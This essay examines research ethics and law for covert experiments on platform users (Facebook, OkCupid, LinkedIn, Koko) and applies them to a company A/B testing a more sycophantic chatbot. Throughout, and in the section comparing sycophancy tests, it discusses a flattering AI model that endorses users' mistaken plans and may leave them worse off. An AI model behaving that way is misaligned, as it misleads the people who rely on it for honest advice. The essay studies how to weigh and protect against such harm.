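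Critics raised the issue of consent most often. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan pointed out in *Ain't Just the Meat It Is Also the Motion* that the researchers claimed to have consent from all 689,003 people and never argued that they could do without it. They based this claim on a policy that few had read and that didn't mention research until four months after the experiment.

Defenders mostly gave up that claim and argued that specific consent had been unnecessary. Meyer and five co-authors made this argument in *Nature*, on behalf of 27 other ethicists. One of the six, the philosopher Alex John London, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014) that users could reasonably expect Facebook to change the ranking of posts, but that it would have been better to ask them. Yarkoni noted that federal rules let an IRB waive consent when a study poses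 minimal risk and meets certain other conditions, and thought many boards would have done so here.

Boards may well have done so, but none was asked to. The public reaction also weakened London's point about expectations. Yarkoni had first assumed that most people knew how constantly websites experiment on them, but within days admitted in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* that this was clearly wrong. Seeking consent need not have ruined the study. As some critics suggested, Facebook could have told people that it would alter their feeds during one of the next ten weeks, without saying which week or how.

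The outrage is a poor guide to what users would have accepted. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, asked 3,539 online workers about several experiments, including one modelled on Facebook's. People who had already heard of the real experiment answered so differently from the rest that the researchers focused on the 2,102 who hadn't.

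Users could not opt out of the experiment. Defenders replied that unhappy users were free to leave Facebook, but people can't withdraw from an experiment they don't know about. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told the Los Angeles Times that users had nowhere else to go, since leaving meant cutting themselves off from their social networks. A setting that let users decline all research would have been little burden to Facebook, and because the site had hundreds of millions of users, it would hardly have weakened the statistics.

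Facebook didn't debrief anyone after the week-long experiment. Yarkoni argued in its defence that the company could hardly send out explanations every time it adjusted the feed, and that users had agreed to such adjustments. This is a good argument about the thousand or more experiments that Facebook's researchers said it ran each day, but a much weaker one about the experiment that three people wrote up for a scientific journal. Yarkoni himself expected that almost any board would have asked for some kind of debriefing, and the *Nature* statement conceded that Facebook should preferably have provided it.

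The experiment also had no safeguards for vulnerable people. The only eligibility condition the paper mentions is viewing Facebook in English. Caplan thought that minors were probably included, and nothing in the published design would have excluded someone with severe depression. Yarkoni answered that the experiment added no risk beyond that of ordinary use, since people on Facebook read about deaths and break-ups all the time, and the company had removed emotional posts but added none. This seems right for a typical user. But hiding most of her friends' cheerful posts for a week would have made a depressed teenager's feed gloomier, and the researchers reported no separate results for people like her.

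Calling the Facebook experiment an attempt to harm users is too strong, although the researchers did expect that it might lower some people's moods, since the paper's main hypothesis was that emotions spread. Caplan called the study an attempt to worsen the moods of a great many people, which is a harm, even if a mild one. Kramer replied that he had never meant to upset anyone and had wanted to check a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel negative or left out. If that worry had been correct, removing happy posts would have cheered people up, so the researchers had competing theories about which users would come off worse.

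The *Nature* article also argued that Facebook changes its feed all the time with unknown emotional effects, so it should be free to measure them. *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, by Meyer and Christopher Chabris, later described the objection to such experiments as a kind of moral illusion.

Many defenders worried more about the backlash than the experiment. Yarkoni predicted that Facebook would keep experimenting but stop publishing the results. The sociologist Robert Dingwall, in *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (Social Science Space, 2014), took the case as evidence that universities over-regulate most social research. Yarkoni's prediction should be taken seriously, because outsiders knew of this experiment only through the paper. It is a reason to reward companies for publishing, but it doesn't excuse the lack of review.

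### Whether companies changed

The dating site OkCupid responded to the controversy by boasting about its own experiments. In July 2014, co-founder Christian Rudder (2014) wrote in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time. OkCupid had told pairs of users whom its algorithm rated a 30 percent match that they were a 90 percent match, and had told some well-matched pairs that they were badly matched.

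The false high scores led people to send more first messages and made them more likely to exchange at least four, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth." Message counts couldn't support this because, as one reader objected beneath the post, people will keep going through several dull messages if they trust the score. OkCupid had shown that a pleasing falsehood raises engagement, but it hadn't measured whether the couples suited each other.

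OkCupid's experiment was closer to a sycophancy test than Facebook's was, because OkCupid gave people a false assessment on which they based personal decisions, while Facebook hid true information. Rudder told WNYC Studios, in *An Imperfect Match*, that the experiment was on a continuum with reweighting the formula, which the company also had to test. But engineers reweight a formula to make its scores more accurate, whereas OkCupid knew that the scores in this experiment were wrong.

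Unlike Facebook, OkCupid told users the correct percentage afterwards. In an interview, Zwillich and Rudder's *It's Not OK Cupid*, Rudder said that the company notified every user who had sent a message under a false percentage. If it notified only those users, it missed the ones with the most to regret, who saw a falsely low percentage and never sent a message.

Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, at first apologised only for poor communication. In October, the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, apologised again and announced a new research policy. According to Meyer's *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, a wider and more senior group of employees would review research, with extra scrutiny for work with academics and for studies of sensitive topics or of groups such as minors. Facebook also promised to explain its research better and to keep publishing some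 of it.

Meyer welcomed the publishing but couldn't tell whether the review would be good, because Facebook hadn't said whether the reviewers had training in research ethics or when they would require informed consent. She was most alarmed by a suggestion that Facebook should rely more on non-experimental methods, which are often worse at establishing causes and not always safer. She also saw no reason why working with a university should bring extra review. The extra review would make sense if Facebook was worried about embarrassment, since academics publish, but an experiment is equally risky for users whether or not an academic is involved.

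Facebook built a review process. A later paper, whose abstract The Living Library reprints, describes employee training and steps for evaluating proposed research. This was a real change from 2012, but the process remained internal. The textbook *Bit by Bit*, in its section *Emotional Contagion*, reports that some observers suspected companies kept running such experiments and stopped talking about them.

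At least one company kept experimenting on users and publishing the results. In 2022, the journal *Science* published experiments on about 20 million users of LinkedIn, the professional networking site. LinkedIn had randomly varied whether its contact-suggestion feature steered people towards close or more distant connections, and researchers from the company and several universities compared how often they changed jobs. Moderately weak ties helped people change jobs most, so some users had probably received less useful suggestions by chance. LinkedIn had not asked users individually for consent. It was trying out versions of a feature it would have offered anyway and had no reason to expect harm, so its experiments look more like a routine candidate test than like Facebook's. But they involved almost 30 times as many people and could affect their jobs. Companies seem to have learned to choose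 less upsetting topics and review studies internally, but to have changed little about consent.

### How a sycophancy test compares

A company that secretly gave randomly chosen users a more sycophantic chatbot would repeat much of what Facebook did. It would rely on terms those users had accepted long before, and it would probably find only a small average effect. If academics helped design the test but saw only anonymous results, their university might again decide that it had nothing to review.

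Kramer could say that he didn't know which group would fare worse. A company running a deliberate exposure test couldn't call any harm unexpected, because its researchers run the test precisely because they suspect that one arm harms people. They already have some evidence, since Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked to a flattering model were less willing to repair a relationship.

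The exposure is also more personal with a chatbot. Kramer and colleagues stressed that posts in a News Feed are not directed at anyone in particular. A chatbot answers a user's question about her own marriage or debts, and she may take the answer for an impartial opinion. Yarkoni's best argument, that Facebook only removed posts, does not apply here because a sycophantic model writes new text that supports the user's mistake, as OkCupid's false scores supported an unpromising match.

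A sycophancy test might have a purpose that counts in its favour. A company could run one to decide whether to withdraw a model that millions of people already use, and those people would benefit if it did. Facebook also claimed a protective purpose, but only after the outcry, when Kramer wrote of caring about the site's emotional impact. The paper had introduced the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are "more engaging". An AI company could make the same claim more credible by writing down in advance which welfare outcome it will measure and what result would make it withdraw the model.

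## What users consent to when they accept terms of service

Kramer and his co-authors counted acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. A company that tested a sycophantic chatbot on its users would probably have to make the same claim, since most users have consented only by accepting general terms of service when they opened an account.

Caplan was right about when Facebook's policy began to mention research. The version in force during the experiment dated from September 2011. According to *In re*, a case page by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that version did not mention using people's data for research, testing or analysis. In May 2012, after the experiment, Facebook added "internal operations, including troubleshooting, data analysis, testing, research and service improvement". The Benton Institute's *Facebook Added 'Research'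 To User Agreement 4 Months After Emotion Manipulation Study* notes that Facebook itself published a marked-up comparison of the two versions, so the dates are not in much doubt.

*Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) reports that the new wording followed an audit by the Irish data protection authority. It also reports Facebook's reply that it had always asked permission to use people's information to provide and improve its services, and that companies use information this way whether or not their policies contain the word "research". Nothing in this account suggests that Facebook added the word to cover the experiment.

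The missing word weakens the paper's claim, but including it wouldn't have helped users much. Both versions of the policy covered what Facebook could do with information it held, without telling people that Facebook might change what they saw to find out how they would react. Chatbot companies' terms leave out much the same information.

### What chatbot companies' terms permit

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to use people's messages and the chatbot's replies to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services, and to change the services in the usual course of developing them. Research appears in a separate document, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), whose May version lists among its purposes "to improve and develop our Services and conduct research". Under the terms, the privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms", so a user who accepts them has been told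 she should read the document that mentions research but has not agreed to it. A newer version of the policy took effect in September and still covers research, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, from an archive of company policies.

Anthropic gives itself more freedom to change its product. In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company reserves the right to modify its services "at any time without notice to you". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms* shows that these terms were still in place in October 2026. Anthropic's privacy policy, in the July 2026 version archived by ConductAtlas, allows the company to use personal data to improve its services and for "broader research on AI-related topics such as the societal impacts of AI".

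The same revision added a section on data from people who join Anthropic's studies, surveys or interviews. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes this as data the company collects "if you choose to take part". Users can therefore decide whether to be interviewed, but Anthropic's terms give them no similar choice about which version of Claude they talk to.

Google (2026) warns users of its Gemini chatbot not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see or Google to use to improve its services. Users can change a setting to stop Google from using their chats to improve its AI models. However, according to the notice archived by ConductAtlas, that setting doesn't stop Google from anonymizing chats and using the resulting data to improve its services.

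All three companies let users keep at least some of their conversations out of training. These settings control what happens to a conversation afterwards and don't affect which model produces the replies, so a user who has switched off training could still receive the more sycophantic model in an A/B test. OpenAI's May policy also lists controls for memory, advertising, cookies and deletion, but none for product tests.

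Even the training opt-out has exceptions that matter for such a test. When a user rates a reply, Anthropic receives the related conversation and may use it for training even if she has opted out. Thumbs-up ratings are a standard measure of approval, so users may give up part of their opt-out by providing the ratings that decide an A/B test.

A company could still argue that its terms authorize the test. They allow it to change the service and to analyse how people use it, and an A/B test does both at once. This is a plausible reading of the contract, but informed consent requires more than a contract does.

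### Comparing terms with informed consent

OpenAI tells users that replies may be "incomplete, incorrect, or offensive" and that they must check replies before relying on them. This is a fair warning about mistakes, but it does little to guard against flattery, because a user who is told her plan is excellent has less reason to check it. The terms also don't disclose that the company may compare two versions of a model by giving them to different users, or that it may have doubts about the version she gets. OpenAI writes instead that it is constantly working to make its services "more accurate, reliable, safe, and beneficial". A careful reader would take this to mean that any new version is meant to be an improvement.

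Few people read terms of service carefully. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98 percent missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child. Neither study involved chatbots, but people probably don't read a chatbot's terms more closely.

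Courts can enforce a contract that the customer didn't understand, but in research, understanding is part of what makes consent valid. For this reason, Merriman (2014) argues in *Ethical Issues in the Employment of User-generated Content as Experimental Stimulus* that terms of service would probably fail a formal ethics review. Few users read the terms, and those who do would struggle to understand them because lawyers write them for other lawyers.

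It is less clear whether users agree voluntarily. The terms are take-it-or-leave-it, but chatbot users can leave more easily than Facebook users could. They can switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini without losing touch with their friends, and OpenAI lets them export their chat history. But they can't keep using ChatGPT and refuse the tests. Leaving would be a real loss for people as attached to a model as GPT-4o's last users were, and those people might also be among the most easily harmed by flattery.

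The same problem applies to withdrawing from a study. OpenAI tells users that they are "free to stop using our Services at any time", but, as with Facebook, that is little use to someone who doesn't know about the study. A ChatGPT user who wants to leave an A/B test also has to give up ChatGPT, whereas a patient who leaves a drug trial normally goes back to ordinary treatment.

The terms also limit the companies' liability, which has no place in a research consent form because the Common Rule forbids researchers to include waivers of legal rights. OpenAI limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's limit is the greater of $100 or six months' payments. Both limits apply only as far as the law allows. If a court upheld them, a free user harmed in a test could recover at most $100.

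### Why terms may be enough for ordinary tests

Defenders of terms-of-service consent can concede most of this and still have a good argument. Chatbot users know that software changes, and most would probably think a company careless if it released a new version to everyone without first testing it on a few people. They may also be more aware of testing than Facebook users were in 2014, because ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies to choose between.

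Asking users to consent to each experiment isn't practical, because people in tens of experiments at once would soon click through the consent forms as quickly as they clicked through the terms. A company also couldn't offer a version known to be safe to people who refuse. They would still get some model, usually the current one, and the company may never have measured how that model affects people's lives.

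Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *All the world's a laboratory?*, answer that a common practice can still be wrong. They are right, but the argument above depends on what users expect, not on what companies usually do. If users expect such tests, running one doesn't take advantage of their ignorance. For a routine candidate test, accepting the terms seems to be enough, although "permission" describes it better than "informed consent".

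That permission no longer applies when the company has a specific reason to worry. A regular at a restaurant expects the chef to try new recipes and doesn't ask to approve each one, but she hasn't agreed to eat a dish that two of the cooks think has gone off. Similarly, a user in a flagged candidate test would want to know about the concern, and she expected to be a test subject only on the assumption that there was none. A deliberate exposure test is even further from what she expects.

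When terms of service allow a company to "improve" its service, few users would guess that this could include making their own chatbot worse for several weeks in a deliberate exposure test. The company might reply that even such a test improves the service because everyone benefits from what the company learns, and in one sense this is true.

A company unsure what its users expect could run a survey like Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's, describing its planned test to a few thousand users before enrolling anyone. If most objected, the company could no longer claim that users expect such tests. Approval from most would be evidence about users in general, but it would not be consent from the people who later took part.

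### Asking without giving the test away

Several arrangements fall between terms of service and a full consent form, and they tell people something about the experiment but not which version they have. They differ in how much they distort people's behaviour and in who is likely to agree.

In a **standing opt-in panel**, the company invites users to receive experimental versions and warns them that some may be worse than the standard one, for instance by being curt, inaccurate or too agreeable. Members don't know when a test is running. After a few months of ordinary use, most will probably stop wondering whether they are using an experimental version, so the warning should distort their behaviour only slightly. OpenAI's plan for an opt-in testing phase, announced after the April 2025 episode, could become such a panel if the company also told people about the risks.

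The panel would need only a small share of users to volunteer. The welfare survey described earlier would require 160,000 people across both arms, or about one in 3,000 of the people who used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. Even the test for a crisis that affects one or two users in 10,000 would need only about one in 1,000 of those weekly users.

A bigger problem is that volunteers are unusual. Enthusiasts would join in large numbers, while someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort might not want anyone to interfere with it. Randomly assigning volunteers to versions still gives a fair comparison among them, but other users might react differently. The company could partly check this because it routinely tests candidate versions on all users. If volunteers and other users had responded alike to twenty ordinary updates, the company would have some reason, though not proof, to think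 they would respond alike to flattery.

Under broad consent, the company asks every user once, separately from sign-up, whether it may include them in a class of studies. It might explain that these studies vary the chatbot's tone, response length, memory and readiness to agree, and that some versions could give worse advice. Because readiness to agree is only one item on the list, the explanation reveals little about what a particular study is testing. Users who decline keep the standard version without penalty.

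Asking for consent in a pop-up would reach people who would never look for a panel, so the group should be more typical. But many people will click whatever makes the pop-up disappear, which brings back the problem of unread terms. If the company ticks "yes" in advance, it will get a large sample, but with very little consent. If it makes people choose, those who refuse may be more sceptical and perhaps harder to flatter, and the study would then overstate the effect on other users.

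Merriman objects that blanket, one-time consent can't cover every risk, since a harmless experiment may be followed by a harmful one. The company could partly answer this objection by setting limits in its consent request, such as promising that no one will use an experimental version for more than four weeks and that the permission expires after a year. It would still need to ask again before running a study riskier than the ones it had described.

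People can agree in advance to be deceived, which researchers call **authorized deception**. Before a particular study, researchers tell people that they are hiding something about it and will explain at the end, and people can decline. Participants agree not to know the study's purpose, but the company would still have to warn them about the risk. It could tell them that the chatbot's advice may be less reliable than usual and that they shouldn't base a major decision on it.

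This distorts behaviour more than the other arrangements, because people who know something is being hidden from them tend to look for it. If their suspicion lowers everyone's ratings equally, it does little damage, since the effect cancels out when the company subtracts one arm's average from the other's. But if it helps people notice flattery, the effect does not cancel out, because only one arm contains the extra flattery.

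Suppose that unsuspecting users give the more sycophantic model a thumbs-up two percentage points more often than the other model. If one participant in five recognizes the flattery and rates both models alike, the difference falls to 1.6 points. To detect it, the company needs 16 × 0.16 / 0.016² = 10,000 ratings per arm instead of 6,400, which a large chatbot company can easily collect. But if those suspicious participants are annoyed and give the flattering model a thumbs-up eight points less often, the overall difference is zero (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0), and the company might wrongly conclude that ordinary users wouldn't prefer the flattering model. It should therefore ask participants what they thought the study was about before telling them.

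The warning would probably also make people more careful with the advice, so the study would tend to understate harm to welfare. A company that found harm anyway should take it very seriously. People who already trust the company are more likely to agree to be deceived, and people whom a chatbot has misled before may well refuse.

Debriefing can correct what participants believe, but it can't reverse decisions they have already made. A participant who learns that the chatbot praised her business plan because it was instructed to can reconsider the plan, but by then she may have resigned from her job. The company would have to debrief participants quickly, including those who leave the experiment early, and let them withdraw their data.

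### Koko's AI-assisted messages

A January 2023 case involving Koko, a small mental health service, shows how much can depend on exactly what users were told. Koko lets people ask for emotional support and receive replies from other users. In a test the previous October, it let users writing replies draft them with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. They could send a draft unchanged, edit it or reject it. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages.

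Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the results on Twitter. Recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote on their own, and response times had halved. But, he wrote, "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". Many readers understood this to mean that Koko had sent machine-written sympathy to distressed people and told them only afterwards. They called the experiment unethical because it lacked both informed consent and IRB approval.

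Morris replied that they had misunderstood him, and that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. He told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the feature when users joined, and that each message carried a note saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to include the note. The article also reports his view that the experiment was exempt from informed consent. Whether an exemption applied is a legal question, and no IRB had considered it.

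If Morris's account is right, Koko told its users much more than Facebook did. The label gave them relevant information when they needed it, but left out that they were part of a test. Only the people who wrote replies could decide whether to use the bot. Their choice can't count as consent from the people who had asked for help, who were more likely to be in distress and received whatever the writers sent.

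If every AI-assisted message carried the label, recipients preferred these messages even though Koko had told them about the bot. That would be mildly encouraging for a company that wants to tell users more without ruining its test. But Koko published no controlled comparison of labelled and unlabelled messages, and some recipients may not have noticed the label.

Koko ended the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile", despite their high ratings. OpenAI faced a similar conflict in April 2025 and trusted its users' ratings over its testers' unease. Koko's team had no better measure of welfare than OpenAI did, but it gave up a popular feature because of its own doubts.

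### Minors and people in crisis

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that people seeking mental health support are vulnerable and that companies should "overly disclose" what they are doing. Koko said that most of the more than two million people who had used its services were adolescents, according to New Scientist.

Better-worded terms alone can't solve the problem of consent for minors. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, but OpenAI accepts users from age 13, with a parent's permission if they are under 18. A parent who lets her son use ChatGPT for homework has not agreed to let the company test a flattering companion on him. To enrol him in a deliberate exposure test, researchers would normally need her permission for that study as well as his own agreement. OpenAI already estimates users' ages to give them an age-appropriate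 experience, and it could use those estimates to exclude likely minors from such a test, though the estimates would miss some teenagers.

A crisis is harder to plan for because it can begin after someone has agreed. A woman who joins a testing panel in March may be able to judge the risk. By June she may be suicidal or losing touch with reality, and unable to reconsider. Her earlier agreement doesn't settle what the company may do to her then.

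Puschmann and Bozdag cite the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's conditions for social experiments, one of which is that researchers either exclude vulnerable people or protect them. But flattery may hurt vulnerable people most, so a test confined to healthy adults could make a dangerous model look safe. Including vulnerable people to measure the damage would be much worse, because it would expose them to the greatest risk when they are least able to refuse it.

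To protect users, the company would have to watch for signs of crisis throughout the test and immediately move anyone who shows them to the less sycophantic model. Companies have some of the means to do this. OpenAI, for example, can alert parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's if it detects a serious safety concern. The company should still count the users it moves among those harmed, under the model they were first assigned. Otherwise, the results would leave out the worst cases from the model that drove more users into crisis.

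## When the law requires consent or ethics review

Terms of service are a poor way to obtain consent, but this has no legal consequence for most American companies because the Common Rule rarely applies to them. Other laws might apply, including a Maryland statute, US consumer law and, in Europe, the AI Act and data protection rules. Few legislators had sycophancy tests in mind when they wrote these laws, so applying the laws to such tests takes a good deal of interpretation.

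### Who the Common Rule binds

Under settled law, the Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines an institution as any public or private entity, so companies get no special exemption. If OpenAI took a federal grant to study flattery, it would have to promise in writing to follow the rule and, unless the study was exempt, certify that an IRB had approved it before the study began. Neither requirement would apply if OpenAI paid for the same study itself.

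Separate federal rules cover privately funded studies that collect data for products the Food and Drug Administration regulates, as *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* (2019) explains. A company that sold a chatbot as a treatment for depression could come under those rules, but a company that sold a general chatbot normally wouldn't, even if many users talk to it about depression.

Policymakers have known about this gap for decades. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014), a trade report for research administrators, President Clinton and others argued on moral grounds for closing it. But the prevailing view was that regulating all human research would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, especially since most of the newly covered studies would carry little risk.

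Most American universities apply the Common Rule to all their research on people, whoever funds it. They could once commit to this formally by ticking a box on the Federalwide Assurance, a form filed by every institution that does federally funded research. *Major Effects of Revised Common Rule on Regulation of Clinical Research* (Ropes & Gray, 2017) reported that the government planned to drop this option. In 2024, NCURA Magazine, a magazine for university research administrators, was still explaining what institutions that had ticked the box should report. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics, has since described a revised form without the box. Universities can still apply the rule to all their research as internal policy, but the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) will no longer oversee research that only such a policy covers.

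Cornell had made the broader commitment by the time the Facebook paper appeared, so private funding alone didn't excuse the study from review. The university's review board relied instead on the finding that Hancock was not engaged in human research.

### What counts as research

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An A/B test is certainly systematic. It also involves human subjects, because the definition includes anyone about whom an investigator gathers and analyses information through an intervention. Changing a person's environment for research purposes can count as an intervention. The information need not identify anyone, so a company covered by the rule couldn't escape it by stripping names from the data.

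The hardest part of the legal definition of research to apply is "generalizable knowledge". The technology blog Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) argued that Facebook ran its experiment to improve its own service, and that publishing the results later didn't make it research in the legal sense. Federal guidance partly supports this. HHS advises, in an answer about projects to improve the quality of health care, that intending to publish does not by itself make a project research. But the same answer, which the University of Illinois' *Does publication make it research?* quotes at greater length, adds that a project may involve research even if nobody intends to publish it.

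Whether a test counts as research therefore depends on what it is designed to find out. On that reading, a routine candidate test is probably not research, because it compares one release with the next and the answer is of little use to anyone else. A deliberate exposure test asks whether flattery makes people like a chatbot more while leaving them worse off. The answer would be as useful to Anthropic as to OpenAI, so the test looks like research even if the company never shows the results to anyone. A flagged candidate test could go either way. If the company wants to know only whether to ship the model, it can fairly claim to be testing a product. If it adds a welfare survey to learn how flattery affects people, the test moves closer to research, although the survey is the part most likely to protect users.

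The choice of welfare outcome can also affect how the law classifies a study. Under the Common Rule, a study is a clinical trial if it assigns people in advance to different interventions and measures "biomedical or behavioral health-related outcomes". A federally funded test that assigned people to different chatbots and measured their depression would seem to qualify, even if no one involved considered it medical research.

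Some research that meets the definition is still exempt from most of the rule. Since 2018, one exemption has covered "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree beforehand to take part. The intervention must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. Researchers may mislead participants about the study's purpose only if the participants agreed in advance to be misled. A ten-minute conversation with a flattering chatbot might qualify if participants had agreed to this, but a covert test lasting several weeks would not.

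### When a university takes part

A university that helps with a study must also decide whether it is "engaged" in the research. Under HHS's *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions*, which OHRP issued in 2008, an institution is engaged if its employees obtain data for the research by intervening or interacting with subjects, obtain identifiable private information about them, or obtain their consent. It is not engaged if its employees only analyse coded data and cannot get the key that would identify people, or if they only write the paper. Cornell applied this guidance to the Facebook study, although strictly it covers only research that HHS conducts or supports.

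Neither list mentions designing an experiment. Suppose a professor writes instructions that make a chatbot more flattering, and the company's engineers give that version to half the users. On a narrow reading, she has neither intervened nor interacted with anyone. But the guidance also treats manipulating a subject's environment as engagement, and its examples include "orchestrating environmental events or social interactions". Writing instructions for how a chatbot talks to users seems fairly close to that. The guidance says the answer depends on the specific facts and may be complex, so two university boards could reasonably disagree.

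Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, uses the term "IRB laundering" for when a regulated institution hands enough of the work to an unregulated one to avoid both review and consent. Grimmelmann considered stopping this the most urgent task in the field.

A university can have a good reason not to review a company's experiments. *The Upworthy Research Archive* collects 32,487 experiments run by Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines on its readers. Cornell's board found that US research rules did not govern the academics' work on the archive, because the data contained nothing about individuals and Upworthy had run the tests alone years earlier. This was a much better reason than the board had in the Facebook case, because the academics who built the archive could not have affected the safety of the experiments, whereas Facebook's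 academic partners had helped design the Facebook study.

The table applies these rules to one sycophancy test, assuming the test counts as research and no exemption applies. It leaves out state law.

| Arrangement | Does anyone require IRB review? |
|---|---|
| The company pays for the test, runs it and keeps the results | No |
| The company does the same but publishes the results | Federal law doesn't, but a journal may |
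| Academics help with the design and the paper but see only anonymous results | Probably not the university; a journal may |
| Academics interview users or read identifiable chats | The university usually does |
| A federal agency funds the test | Yes, under the Common Rule |

The users face the same risk in every row, but the rows differ in who else is involved and who will find out. *Exploring Ethics* (2025) notes that peer-reviewed journals typically require ethics approval even where the law does not, so a company that wants to publish should get approval before it starts. A company that doesn't plan to publish can skip this step, and it has less reason to bring in a psychologist to interview users, since her university would probably insist on review.

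In a survey reported in *United in Big Data?* (2023), many scholars complained that they faced stricter rules than private firms did. The paper also warns that academics who work with companies may seem to be trying to avoid those rules. Reviewing company research whether or not it is published could reduce the incentive for secrecy. Grimmelmann favours this approach and, according to AcaWiki's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, thinks a review board could operate as an internal control within the company. Such a board would at least make managers aware of what their employees were doing to users, though it would be much less independent than an outside one.

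### The Maryland argument

Maryland removed the funding condition in 2002. Its House Bill 917 requires anyone conducting research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, "notwithstanding" any federal provision that limits those regulations to certain research. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* shows that the law was still in force in January 2025. The Maryland Attorney General (2002), J. Joseph Curran, wrote to the governor that the bill was meant to fill the gap left by the federal rule. He concluded that it removed the funding limit but kept the federal exemptions.

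In September 2014, Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, both then at the University of Maryland's law school, argued that Facebook and OkCupid had violated this statute. They said the companies had done research on human subjects by altering what people saw or were told in order to study their reactions. Some of those people were in Maryland, where the statute applies regardless of who funds the research, and neither company had obtained informed consent or IRB approval.

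The professors had also asked Facebook and OkCupid for review board minutes, which a less familiar part of the statute requires boards to show to anyone who asks. CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* reports that Facebook refused and OkCupid never answered. The professors took this as an admission that neither company had a board. They then wrote to the state's attorney general, Doug Gansler, and, according to MediaPost, asked him to seek a court order stopping both companies from experimenting on users without informed consent.

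Facebook replied that neither the Common Rule nor the Maryland law applied to research "conducted under these circumstances". Techdirt objected more broadly that the professors' reading would produce absurd results, such as requiring an IRB for a blog that rotated headlines to see which drew more readers, a film studio that surveyed a preview audience, or a company that asked people whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi.

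Maryland also adopted the federal definition of research and the federal exemptions, which weakens the objection. A blogger who wants to know which headline works on her own site probably isn't seeking generalizable knowledge. Many surveys of adults are exempt, and the federal rules specifically exempt taste tests of ordinary foods. Under the professors' reading, companies would still face considerable uncertainty about larger tests, since a company that runs thousands of experiments will sometimes learn things that apply beyond its own product. A company also can't let the engineers running a test decide whether the test is exempt. Curran's letter quotes federal advice that investigators should not have that authority.

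It is also unclear whether the law applies based on where the researchers are or where their subjects are. The Maryland Attorney General describes it as covering research "conducted in Maryland". Facebook's researchers worked in California, but some of their subjects were presumably in Maryland. If only the researchers' location matters, the law would apply to few chatbot companies. If the subjects' location is enough, it would cover almost every test on American users unless the company excluded people in Maryland.

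Gansler didn't resolve either question. He said his office would look into the allegations and wanted to meet the companies. He added that they had already stopped the experiments and that the state often found common ground with companies quickly. No lawsuit is known to have followed. The statute also limited his powers. According to the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health*, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction but cannot duplicate federal enforcement, or sue if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is unwarranted.

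The Maryland argument therefore remains untested. The law's text and Curran's letter strongly support the professors' position on funding, but the meaning of "research" and the reach of the law remain open. Of the three kinds of chatbot test, a deliberate exposure test on users in Maryland would give a future attorney general the clearest case. Because its purpose is to learn how people respond to flattery, a company could hardly describe it as choosing between headlines.

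### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies regardless of who funds their research. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that matters to the consumer's choices. Both false statements and omissions can be deceptive.

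EPIC filed a complaint about the Facebook experiment with the FTC on July 3, 2014. It alleged that Facebook had deceived users by not telling them they might be subjects of behavioural testing, and by giving outside researchers access to their data. It also alleged that Facebook had breached a 2012 consent order, a settlement in which the company had promised not to misrepresent how it handled people's information.

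The first allegation was the strongest. The claim about outside researchers was hard to reconcile with Cornell's statement that Hancock had seen only results, and the consent order was issued in July 2012, six months after the experiment. The FTC never announced a case over the study. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order, but for other conduct, such as letting apps collect data about users' friends. Companies can't infer from the FTC's silence whether the experiment was lawful, since agencies decline to pursue complaints for many reasons.

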